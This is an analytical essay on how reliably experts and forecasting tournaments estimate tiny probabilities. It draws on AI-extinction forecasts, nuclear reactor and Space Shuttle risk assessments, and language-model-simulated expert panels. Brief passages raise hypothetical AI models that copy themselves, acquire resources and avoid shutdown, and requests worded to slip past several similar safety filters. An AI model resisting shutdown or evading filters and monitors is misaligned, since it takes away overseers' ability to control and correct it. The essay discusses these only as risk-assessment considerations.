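In the tournament, the people who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. The median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters by reciprocal score, and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, who were just five people. This may not be a good reason to trust the lower numbers. Hadshar notes that the superforecasters did better overall only because they were better at predicting one another. They are a fairly small social group who often discuss forecasts together, and both groups predicted the experts' views about equally well.

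In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, who invented the method, call reciprocal scores only a "silver standard", to be used cautiously as a substitute for real accuracy.

### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations and was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both easily beat educated members of the public. But the typical participant did worse than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but not by enough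 to beat the rule that extended the trend.

Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology and too little in AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. The first three concern benchmarks, which are standard tests of a model's abilities.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
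| Score on MMLU (academic and professional subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these four outcomes were independent, they would favor the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. They are far from independent, since a single mistake about the pace of AI progress would explain all four.

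The Olympiad result on its own is modest evidence of overconfidence, since events with a probability of 2.3% still happen about one time in 43. One hypothesis is that superforecasters' 2.3% forecasts about AI are accurate, and another is that such events really happen 20% of the time. The gold medal was about nine times more probable under the second hypothesis, so it should multiply the odds in favor of that hypothesis by about nine.

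This result is much weaker evidence about judgments of one in a million. Even if the gold medal had been certain in 2022, 2.3% would have been too low by a factor of only 43. The same error in a one-in-a-million judgment would mean a true probability of about 1 in 23,000. The actual error could be much larger, since people in the 1977 experiments became more overconfident as their odds became more extreme. There may also be no error, because a person can misjudge how fast AI will improve and still be right that it won't kill everyone by 2030.

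The AI forecasts bear on one part of the extinction estimate, the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is developed. FRI asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters' median was 1% and the experts' was 9%. Suppose AI could cause extinction by 2030 only if AGI exists by then. The superforecasters' extinction estimate of 10⁻⁶ would then imply a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction given AGI. If the chance of AGI were really 50%, the chance of extinction would rise to 5 × 10⁻⁵. This is only an illustration, because group medians don't multiply exactly. But better information about AI progress can raise the 1% by a factor of at most 100, and none of the 38 questions tested the 1 in 10,000 estimate.

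FRI had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run estimates to trust. It found that participants' accuracy had close to zero correlation with their estimates of the various long-term risks, and none of the correlations were significant. With so few questions, FRI could easily have missed a weak relationship. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, an essay by a participant in an earlier tournament, estimates that it takes about 100 questions to distinguish consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones.

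### Are the estimates too unreliable for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on any of these estimates. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in only three ways.

One way to justify a probability is to count similar past events, as car insurers do. There are no such events for extinction by AI, and some critics think comparisons with extinct animals or the Industrial Revolution are no help in judging whether people could lose control of a superintelligent system. Another way is to deduce the probability from a reliable theory. This works for asteroids because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones, but no such theory exists for AI. Forecasters therefore have to rely on their own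 judgment, which a good track record might support.

They consider FRI's tournament the best exercise of its kind and use its results as evidence. A quarter of the AI experts put extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least 100 times lower. The participants' written arguments did not rest on quantitative models. Some wrote that AI might cool the planet to help computers run faster, and others wrote that it might look for resources in space and leave people alone.

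Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good track record wouldn't help, because errors about rare events barely affect scores. They imagine one forecaster who knows every true probability and another who also knows them but never answers below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, showing that the first forecaster is better would take about a hundred million forecasts with a logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates remote risks.

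This conclusion is too strong. In their example, only one event in a hundred has a probability below 1%, so the ordinary questions outweigh the rare ones. An evaluator could instead look only at the events the second forecaster put at 1%. If these events were independent and really had probabilities around one in a million, about 300 non-occurrences would be enough to show that 1% was too high. The evaluator still wouldn't know whether the right figure was one in a thousand or one in a million.

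Narayanan and Kapoor expect the published estimates to be too high, partly because people who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to study it. Selection could also make estimates too low. In a 2024 interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who is FRI's research director, said that the most worried experts may have been too busy working on the risks to take part. But he also recalled three superforecasters who declined because they thought the risks weren't real, which would have raised that group's estimates.

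Narayanan and Kapoor focus on overestimates because they put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict AI development. By the same standard, a developer who defends a release by citing a one-in-a-million risk should have to justify that number. A commenter on their essay argued similarly that if the forecasts are so unreliable, they can't support confidence that restrictions are unnecessary either.

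Another commenter asked what forecasters were assuming about safety work. If astronomers were certain to deflect any asteroid that threatened the Earth, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but only because they were ready to act. In the same way, a forecaster may give AI extinction a low probability because they expect developers and governments to take precautions. That low probability would not be a reason to drop the precautions, because it depends on them being taken.

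### Taleb and Tetlock on rare disasters

Researchers also disagree about whether probabilities of yes-or-no events are useful for managing disasters at all. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) criticized the use of tournaments for extreme risks, calling it the "superforecasting" masquerade. They were writing about pandemics, whose death tolls are fat-tailed, meaning a few enormous events account for most of the deaths.

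The mathematical part of their case is clearest in a later paper by Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), *The Probability Conflation*. Let *P*(*K*) be the probability that a disaster kills more than *K* people. The expected number of deaths from disasters above that threshold is

*G*(*K*) = *K* × *P*(*K*) + ∫ *P*(*x*) d*x*, with the integral running from *K* upward.

The first term treats every such disaster as if it killed exactly *K* people, and the integral adds the deaths beyond *K*. If the tail follows a power law, with *P*(*x*) proportional to *x*⁻ᵅ and α above 1, the total is α/(α − 1) times the first term. That is twice the first term when α = 2 and 11 times when α = 1.1. Two forecasters who agree on the chance of more than a million deaths could therefore differ more than fivefold on the expected number of deaths. When α is 1 or less, the formula gives an infinite total, although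 the world's population sets a limit in reality. Taleb and colleagues think that pandemics and wars fall in this range.

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, in *False Dichotomy Alert*, replied that US intelligence agencies had sponsored the superforecasting program to improve analysts' answers to questions that would soon resolve, not to measure tail risks. The organizers had deliberately chosen events that experts gave a 10% to 90% chance of happening. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledged that no one had tested superforecasters on tail risks, and that there are sound statistical reasons to expect their methods to help less as events become rarer.

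Tetlock and colleagues also argue that their critics can't do without probabilities. Taleb and colleagues favor strong precautions against systemic risks, but they accept that some claims of risk are frivolous. Tetlock and colleagues ask how anyone could identify the frivolous ones without judging how likely they are. Without such judgments, anyone with a frightening story could block genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider. They also ask what a prudent US president would have done in 2019 after raising the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%.

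In their 2023 reply, Taleb and colleagues doubted the practical value of small refinements, such as changing the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17%. They want decision-makers to use extreme value theory to study the whole distribution.

Their mathematical objection applies less to extinction than to smaller disasters. Extinction has a fixed death toll of about eight billion, so multiplying it by the probability does give the expected deaths. The objection applies in full to "catastrophe" in FRI's tournament, which covers anything from 800 million deaths to eight billion. Extreme value theory also needs a record of past events, which historians can supply for wars and pandemics but not for AI catastrophes, since there have been none.

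The two sides disagree less on the narrower question of one-in-a-million judgments than their tone suggests. Tetlock and colleagues make a good case that people who set priorities can't avoid judging small probabilities, but they have no evidence that superforecasters judge them well.

### Using numbers to find disagreements

Karger defends the estimates on more modest grounds. In the 2024 interview produced by Rodriguez and Harris, he said that policymakers already rely on unstated forecasts when they debate extinction risks, and that published numbers give people something definite to disagree with. He warned against assuming that the truth lies between the two groups' medians, since both could be wrong in the same direction. He suggested that decision-makers try both figures. The disagreement doesn't matter for a policy that makes sense at both 0.3% and 3%, but the case for a policy that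 makes sense only at 3% is uncertain.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a follow-up project with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. According to FRI, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12%. They looked for questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds. Karger said in an interview that even the best of these questions would be expected to close the gap by only about one percentage point.

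The exercise did narrow down what the two groups disagreed about. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. Over the next 1,000 years, the concerned group gave a 40% chance to a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI, and the skeptics gave 30%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about timing, which would have been hard to discover if the groups had described the risk only in words such as "serious" and "remote".

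The skeptics also said their estimate would rise from about 0.1% to 1% if an independent evaluator such as METR concluded that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They put the chance of such a finding by 2030 at about 1%. An observer can't verify the 0.1%, but can check whether an evaluator reaches that conclusion and, if so, whether the skeptics raise their estimate.

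None of this shows whether people can tell one in a million from one in a billion. Karger said in 2024 that there was very little research on this, and that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) hoped to have better answers within a year or two. In its 2025 account of the 38 questions, FRI still listed methods for improving low-probability forecasts as future work. Before the tournament, Karger and colleagues had proposed training people to judge probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds. Researchers could run a simulation millions of times and compare people's answers with the true frequency, although skill at judging a simulation might not carry over to AI.

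## The record of expert failure estimates in nuclear power, spaceflight and aviation

Engineers in nuclear power, spaceflight and aviation estimated very small failure probabilities long before the first forecasting tournaments on AI. Some of those estimates are now old enough to compare with the accidents that followed.

### Building a small probability from larger ones

Engineers usually calculate the probability of a disaster from the probabilities of smaller failures instead of guessing it directly. In a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), analysts start with an event that could begin an accident, such as a burst pipe. They draw an event tree, which traces what happens next if each safety system works or fails. For each safety system, they draw a fault tree, which works backward from its failure to the smaller failures that could cause it. At an AND gate, all the listed failures must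 happen together, so analysts multiply their probabilities. At an OR gate, any one of them is enough, so analysts add the probabilities, which is accurate when the probabilities are small.

Suppose a reactor loses its normal cooling once every ten years and then needs at least one of two backup pumps. Each pump fails to start once in a thousand demands. If the pumps fail independently, both fail once in a million demands (10⁻⁶), so the reactor loses all cooling about once in ten million years.

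A single cause, such as a flood or a mistake that the same technician made twice, can disable both pumps. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If one pump failure in ten is of this kind, most of the risk comes from the shared causes, as it does with safety arguments that share an assumption. Both pumps then fail with a probability of about 10⁻⁴ per demand, so the reactor loses all cooling once in 100,000 years instead of once in ten million.

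The result therefore depends mainly on the share of failures with a common cause, which engineers can sometimes measure. If 100 plants test both pumps every month, they should see a joint failure about every eight years if the rate is 10⁻⁴ per test, but only about every 800 years if it is 10⁻⁶. A few decades of records would be enough to tell these rates apart.

A full assessment combines thousands of such calculations into a frequency, for example core-damage accidents per reactor-year. According to the US National Academies, analysts usually add a probability distribution to show how uncertain the frequency is. An assessment can therefore be wrong about the frequency, the uncertainty or both.

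### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission was recruiting Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to estimate the risk of a major reactor accident. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, calls the task "mind-boggling" because a reactor has thousands of safety components. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resulting *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) took three years and about $4 million, and was the first full-scale probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of nuclear power.

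At the time, American commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years without a fuel melt. By the rule of three, that record supported an upper bound of about 1.5% per reactor-year. The study estimated the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000, which is 300 times lower, so nearly all of the confidence in that estimate came from the analysis.

The estimates for the worst accidents were far smaller. For a group of 100 reactors, the study put the chance of an accident killing 1,000 or more people within a short time at one in a million per year, about the same as the chance of a meteor doing so. For a single reactor, that is 1 in 100 million per year, which implies that one core melt in 5,000 would kill that many people. The analysts calculated this from 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and nearby population. They thought their probabilities could be wrong by a factor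 of about five in either direction.

Critics disputed these numbers, and in 1977 the NRC appointed a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review them. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978), Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues found the method sound and the study honest, but they could not determine whether the study's probability of a core melt was too high or too low. They were certain only that the stated uncertainty was too small, though they couldn't say by how much. In a television interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report (*Nuclear Reactors*), Lewis agreed that the findings might be right but that there was no way to measure whether they were.

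The reviewers found errors in both directions. The study did not account for operators improvising during an accident, as they had during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant, which made its estimates too high. It also dealt poorly with failures that share a common cause, which probably made some estimates too low.

Lewis and colleagues' main example was a boiling-water reactor's control rods, which shut the reactor down when they move into the core. The analysts needed the probability that three neighboring rods would all fail. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts, so three independent rods would all fail with a probability of 10⁻¹². If one single-rod failure in a hundred affected all the rods, the probability would be 10⁻⁶. The analysts took the geometric mean of the two, which is the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, and got 10⁻⁹. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness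 of this procedure "boggles the mind". An ordinary average would have given about 5 × 10⁻⁷, 500 times higher.

They preferred an estimate based on experience. In 659 reactor-years, engineers had found one shutdown system that would not have worked, during a test at an American-designed reactor in Germany. If such a fault lasts two weeks on average before a monthly test reveals it, the chance that the system fails when needed is about 6 × 10⁻⁵, four to five times the study's estimate. One failure can support only a rough figure, but it suggests that the study was wrong here by less than an order of magnitude, despite the strange calculation for the rods.

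Lewis and colleagues worried about elicited judgments of events with no record at all, such as the bursting of a reactor's pressure vessel, but they did not object to elicited judgments in general. They compared such judgments to the final odds at a racetrack, which match race results remarkably well over the long run. The study used elicited judgments for individual steps that engineers knew from experience, and nobody supplied one for a core melt as a whole.

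### Core melts predicted and observed

In March 1979, six months after the review, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. American reactors of the types in the study had by then run for several hundred reactor-years. The study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year implied only a 2% chance of a core melt in 400 reactor-years, so it looked much too optimistic.

The same accident looks less surprising today. American reactors of these types have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another core melt. At the study's rate, the chance of at least one core melt in that time was about one in five. The observed rate of roughly 1 in 4,000 reactor-years is about five times the estimate, at the edge of the study's stated uncertainty. But with only one accident, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 160,000 to 1 in 700.

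Some defenders thought the study had been too pessimistic. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high and at most four times too low. If the factor of 12 applied to core melts, the true rate would be about 1 in 240,000 per reactor-year, and the chance of even one melt in 4,000 reactor-years would be under 2%. The report agreed with Lewis that the study was overconfident, and estimated that its error bars were 13 times too small.

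The worldwide record is worse, with eight core-damage accidents in a little more than 15,000 reactor-years, or about 1 in 1,900. At the 1975 estimate of 1 in 20,000, the expected number is 0.75, and the chance of eight or more independent accidents is about 1 in 800,000. That estimate was for two American types of reactor, so this record doesn't refute it, but it shows that nobody should have applied the estimate to reactors worldwide. The accidents were not all independent, since three reactors melted down at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan after a single tsunami in March 2011.

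TEPCO, the operator of Fukushima, had carried out PRAs for its reactors. According to the National Academies, Japanese PRAs covered only internal events, such as equipment failures, and nearly always considered one reactor at a time. They therefore left out a flood that could disable the backup power of several reactors at once. The experiments with fault trees for cars showed that omitted branches are easy to overlook, but in this case Lewis and colleagues had given a warning in 1978, when they doubted the American study's conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk.

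Japanese operators now include earthquakes and tsunamis in their probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs), but their estimates of core damage frequency are still generally between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, well below those for comparable plants in other countries. Checking a rate of 10⁻⁶ would take three million reactor-years without an accident. Near misses provide evidence sooner, because analysts can count how often a plant loses some of its protection and calculate how likely the rest was to fail. Estimates based on near misses, mostly at Western reactors, suggest that safety has improved greatly since Three Mile Island and that the recent rate is close to what current PRAs predict. But these estimates rely on part of the PRA model, so they aren't a fully independent check.

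### The Space Shuttle

NASA's managers and engineers gave very different probabilities for the loss of a Space Shuttle, and the Shuttle's flight record turned out closer to the engineers' estimate. The physicist Richard Feynman collected the estimates while serving on the commission that investigated the loss of the Shuttle Challenger in 1986. Feynman wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing the vehicle and crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose one.

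People disagreed just as much about the main engines alone.

| Who gave the estimate | Chance of failure due to the main engines |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall center | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Feynman made his own estimate from the test record of the Space Shuttle's main engines. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three of these failures were in the second half of that time. He guessed there would be at least one more unexpected failure in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine runs for about 500 seconds per flight, so this gives a failure probability of 1 in 500 per engine per flight, not counting problems engineers already knew about.

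Louis Ullian, the range safety officer responsible for protecting the public from failed rockets, had estimated the failure rate of solid-fuel rockets, like the Shuttle's two boosters, from the record of earlier rockets. Of nearly 2,900, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew. Because the Shuttle did, they wrote, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

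The Space Shuttle flew 135 times, and two flights ended in the loss of the crew, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. If the risk per flight had been 1 in 100,000, as NASA managers estimated, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. At a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, it would have been 39%.

That comparison is a little unfair to the managers, because Feynman spoke to the engineers after Challenger. The 110 flights after Challenger, which included one loss, are a better test. Exactly one loss was still about 330 times as probable if the risk per flight was 1 in 100 as if it was 1 in 100,000, although NASA had also made the Shuttle safer after Challenger.

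The estimate of 1 in 100 was about right even though nobody had examined what would destroy Columbia. Feynman noted that no study like the one of the engines had been made of the external fuel tank or the orbiter, which carried the crew. Columbia broke up because foam from the tank had damaged the orbiter's wing. An estimate based on how often rockets fail can include causes nobody has thought of, whereas a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) includes only those somebody has listed.

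Late in the Shuttle program, NASA used an updated probabilistic risk assessment to re-estimate the risk of earlier flights. It put the risk at around 1 in 10 for the first flights and 1 in 90 for the last ones. At 1 in 10, there was only an 8% chance that the 24 flights before the Challenger accident would all return safely, as they did. If the early figure is right, even the engineers may have been too optimistic about the early Shuttle.

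Those 24 successes were weak evidence of safety, since by the rule of three they supported an upper bound of about 12% on the chance of failure per flight. But NASA officials treated each success as a reason to accept the same risk again. Hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints on several flights. On one flight, the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in a test, and officials called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all. He wrote that a new bridge's design has failed if a beam cracks a third of the way through under the bridge's normal load.

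The rules for the engines weakened in a similar way. The original rule, which Feynman traced to the FAA, required two sample engines to each run without failure for twice the time that NASA wanted to certify. For one set of turbine blades, NASA ended up with a limit of 1,375 seconds at full power, the same running time at which inspectors had found cracks.

### Airliners

Equipment failures very rarely cause airliner crashes, which appears to support the extreme probabilities used in aviation. But by Butler and Finelli's reasoning, testing can't verify that a new design meets the FAA's target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition.

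The sociologist John Downer argues that manufacturers know airliners are reliable mainly from their service history. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, so a new airliner closely resembles earlier ones that have flown for many millions of hours. Investigators find out why airliners crash, and engineers remove the causes. On this account, calculations of reliability are credible because this long record supports them, and they couldn't establish such reliability for a radically new machine.

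A fleet's service record can support an estimate of the total risk from many failure conditions while providing little evidence about how that risk divides among them. If 1,000 airliners each fly 3,000 hours a year, supporting an upper bound of 10⁻⁹ per hour for one failure condition would take 1,000 years without a failure. But if the design has 100 such conditions, the target for all of them together is 10⁻⁷ per hour, which takes only ten years to check.

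The argument also depends on the new design being similar enough to the old one. The 737 had flown for decades when Boeing gave the 737 MAX software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Earlier 737s didn't have this software, so their record was no evidence about it. Two 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

### Delphi and Cooke's classical model

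When there is no service history, engineers often have to ask experts. Structured expert judgment uses a fixed protocol to try to make their answers more reliable. The oldest well-known protocol is the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts give their estimates anonymously, a coordinator sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts revise their estimates over several rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague, and experts may learn about evidence they had missed. But they can also move toward the majority simply because it is the majority, so agreement at the end doesn't prove that the estimates are accurate.

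The statistician Roger Cooke developed a different method, the classical model, which gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions.

1. Experts answer about ten test questions from their own field. The organizers know the answers or will learn them soon, but the experts do not.
2. For each question, an expert gives a median and a range, usually from the 5th to the 95th percentile. About nine true values in ten should be inside a well-calibrated expert's ranges.
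3. The organizers score each expert's calibration, and also how narrow the ranges are, since anyone can be right by giving a very wide range.
4. The product of the two scores becomes the expert's weight, and experts with very poor calibration usually get no weight.
5. The organizers use the weights to combine the experts' answers to the real questions.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) list uses of the method in nuclear safety, civil aviation and public health, and during the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. To validate the method, Cooke and others have calculated the weights from some of the test questions and checked the combined answers on the rest. They have generally found that weighting experts by performance does better than weighting them equally.

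Critics doubt that calibration on test questions carries over to the questions that matter. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, describe a dispute between Cooke and two psychologists, Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe. Bolger and Rowe argue that test questions mostly measure how well people express uncertainty, so a well-calibrated person who knows little about the subject can get more weight than an overconfident specialist. Cooke replies that the weights are meant to measure calibration, and that there is no reason to think it would disappear on the real questions.

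No test of this kind can check estimates of extreme probabilities. Ten questions can expose an expert whose ranges are far too narrow, since a well-calibrated expert has only a 0.16% chance of missing five or more. But the test covers only the 5% tails. Suppose two experts agree that there is a 5% chance of an accident killing more than 100 people. An expert who believes that the probability falls exponentially with the number of deaths would put the chance of more than 1,000 deaths at about 10⁻¹³, while one who believes that it is inversely proportional to the number of deaths would put it at 1 in 200. The classical model could give both experts the same score.

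Test questions can still be about small failure rates, such as the known rate for a common valve, which might be 10⁻⁵ per hour. An expert who gives good ranges for many such rates has shown some ability to judge orders of magnitude, at least for equipment with a record. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, describes experts' percentage errors as "very fat tailed". This is a reason for caution about relying on the average, because a few enormous errors can outweigh many good answers.

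How an organizer combines the estimates also matters more when the probabilities are extreme. If the independent engineer's figure is taken as 1.5 in 100, the four estimates for the Shuttle's engines have an ordinary average of about 1 in 220 and a geometric mean of about 1 in 2,100. No Shuttle was lost because of its main engines in 135 flights, but this only supports an upper bound of about 2% on the chance of such a loss per flight, so even the whole program's record isn't enough to determine which average was better.

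### When experts deserve extra weight

Rae and Alexander reviewed research on whether experts judge safety risks better than other people. They describe three possible advantages that experts might have: information that others lack, an understanding of how a system works, and unusual skill at forecasting in general. For major accidents, information about the past is of limited use because few cases are relevant, and general forecasting skill is hard to identify without a record of rare events. The remaining advantage is understanding, and they conclude that expert judgment plausibly deserves special standing, but only for "well understood local causal mechanisms".

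A structural engineer can judge whether a given load will crack a beam because a few physical laws determine the answer, but no such laws help the engineer judge whether a company will skip an inspection. Rae and Alexander make a similar distinction for climate change, where predicting how a given rate of emissions will affect temperature is a very different task from predicting how governments will respond.

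Experience without feedback may not improve probability judgments much. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, found nine studies that compared experts' judgments of risk with those of the public, which gave little evidence that the experts were more accurate. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, but one experiment found them no better than other people at judging how often certain hands occur, apparently because they had no reason to pay attention.

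Wright and colleagues also question PRA's assumption that people judge the parts of a problem better than the whole. In one of their experiments, forecasts they calculated from people's judgments of simpler events were no better calibrated than direct forecasts of the combined events. This matters less when analysts are combining data, such as a pump's measured failure rate, than when every part is a judgment, because multiplying biased estimates can make the bias worse.

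Rae and Alexander found good evidence for taking a simple average of several experts' estimates, although averaging doesn't help if all the estimates err in the same direction. They found no evidence that more complicated methods, such as fuzzy algorithms or neural networks, make risk forecasts more accurate. They think such methods can do harm by making the result look more certain than it is.

Safety standards set target failure rates that are too low for anyone to demonstrate, so experts never learn whether a system met them. Rae and Alexander argue that an expert who says a system meets such a target is in practice endorsing the design and the way it was built. That endorsement may be worth having, but the very small failure rate attached to it comes from the standard.

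### Ranking weaknesses

Many engineers argue that probabilistic risk assessment is useful because it shows which weaknesses matter most, even if the overall probability is wrong. Lewis and colleagues took this position on the Reactor Safety Study in 1978. They said that nobody should use its absolute values uncritically, but that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission should pay more attention to its ranking of accidents.

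There is good evidence for this view. The study found that a problem with check valves was the largest contributor to core melts in the pressurized-water reactor it examined, and engineers had dealt with it in the affected reactors by the time of the review. The study also ranked small coolant leaks, routine disturbances and human error as important, while regulators concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe. Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's priorities didn't reflect these findings. Six months later, at Three Mile Island, a routine disturbance led to a small leak through a stuck valve, and operators who misunderstood the situation cut back the emergency cooling.

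A ranking of branches is reliable only if the errors in their estimates are similar, or smaller than the gaps between the estimates. In the Reactor Safety Study, the estimate for the three control rods could have been anywhere from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁶, while the failure rate of a common pump might be known within a factor of three. A branch at 10⁻⁹ that depends on a guess about common causes could easily be more dangerous than a well-measured branch at 10⁻⁸. Analysts can also leave a branch out of the ranking entirely, as they did with the tsunami at Fukushima.

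Regulators therefore use the rankings alongside other safeguards. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), writing for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission after Fukushima, still call probabilistic risk assessment an important tool for supporting decisions. The agency combines the results with its staff's engineering judgment. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* and found that every sector combines probabilities with fixed requirements for the worst events. For example, a rule that no single failure may cause a crash applies however unlikely engineers think that failure is.

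### Which of these conditions AI systems share

The better estimates in these industries relied on component data, slowly changing designs, and feedback from accidents. Only some of these exist for AI systems.

The biggest difference between AI and these older technologies is in their components. Jackson and colleagues point out that probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) assumes analysts can specify in advance the ways a system might fail, which is broadly true of reactors and aircraft but not of general-purpose AI. Touzet and colleagues add that people don't assemble an AI model from parts they designed and understand. Training produces the whole model at once by adjusting billions of numbers, so engineers can't test its parts separately as they could test a reactor's pump. Feynman criticized the Shuttle's main engine for a milder version of this problem. Engineers usually test an aircraft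 engine's materials and parts before they build the whole engine, but NASA had designed the Shuttle's engine all at once, which made faults harder to find and fix.

The safeguards around a model are more like ordinary components, because a developer can measure how often a filter misses a dangerous request or a monitor overlooks a forbidden action. Multiplying these rates would still require evidence that the safeguards fail independently, and a request worded to fool one filter may also fool another trained on similar examples.

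AI models accumulate experience much faster than airliners, but they also change much faster. A model that answers a billion queries a day reaches three billion in three days, while a fleet of 1,000 airliners would need 1,000 years to fly three billion hours. This experience helps in estimating the rate of failures that can happen on any query and that somebody would notice. But leading developers release new models several times a year, often with new abilities, and a new ability, like the new software on the 737 MAX, starts with no service history.

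People who judge AI risks get good feedback on common failures, such as wrong answers, but none on catastrophes. Precautions can also hide whether a judgment was right. Wright and colleagues give the example of a waiter who serves customers poorly because they look unlikely to tip, then takes their small tips as proof that he was right about them. A developer who withholds a model because it seems dangerous has a similar problem, because nobody finds out what would have happened if the model had been released.

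## Language models as a source of risk estimates

Few experts understand both AI and a particular danger. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) is a study of how AI changes the risk of ransomware and other attacks. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The ransomware scenario alone required up to 50 estimates from each of them, with reasons, and all the scenarios together required thousands. The researchers used a language model to simulate the experts for most of these estimates.

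### How a model plays a panel

A simulated panel usually follows the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously and revise their answers over several rounds. The researcher writes a prompt containing a role, such as "malware reverse engineer", the question and the evidence. The model outputs a probability and an explanation. It generates each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and a setting called temperature controls how much they vary. The researcher repeats this with other roles, shows each simulated expert a summary of the replies, asks for revised estimates and averages them.

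None of these steps gives the model new information about the world. Assigning a role changes which considerations appear in the model's answer, revision spreads those considerations across the panel, and averaging removes some of the random variation. If the model has learned something false that affects every role, none of the three steps corrects it.

### Fifty experts on one small model

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to simulate a panel of 50 experts. They wrote 40 roles, including a macroeconomist and a technology futurist, and used some of them twice. They set the temperature to 1.5 because the answers were too similar at 0 and useless at 2. The panel answered in up to five rounds, stopping once the standard deviation of its answers fell below ten percentage points. The final figure was a weighted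 mean that gave more weight to experts whose answers had changed little between rounds.

The panel forecast the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. All the questions appeared after the model's training data ended, so that data couldn't have included the outcomes. The panel gave less extreme probabilities than Metaculus's human forecasters and had a better calibration score. Some of the human forecasts drew on more than six months of later news, which put the panel at a disadvantage. The panel also tended to be wrong more often when its members disagreed, although this result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053).

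Good calibration doesn't show that the panel could tell likely events from unlikely ones. Also, 100 questions are too few to test extreme probabilities. If the panel had put all 100 events at one in a million and none had happened, the rule of three would exclude only average probabilities above 3%.

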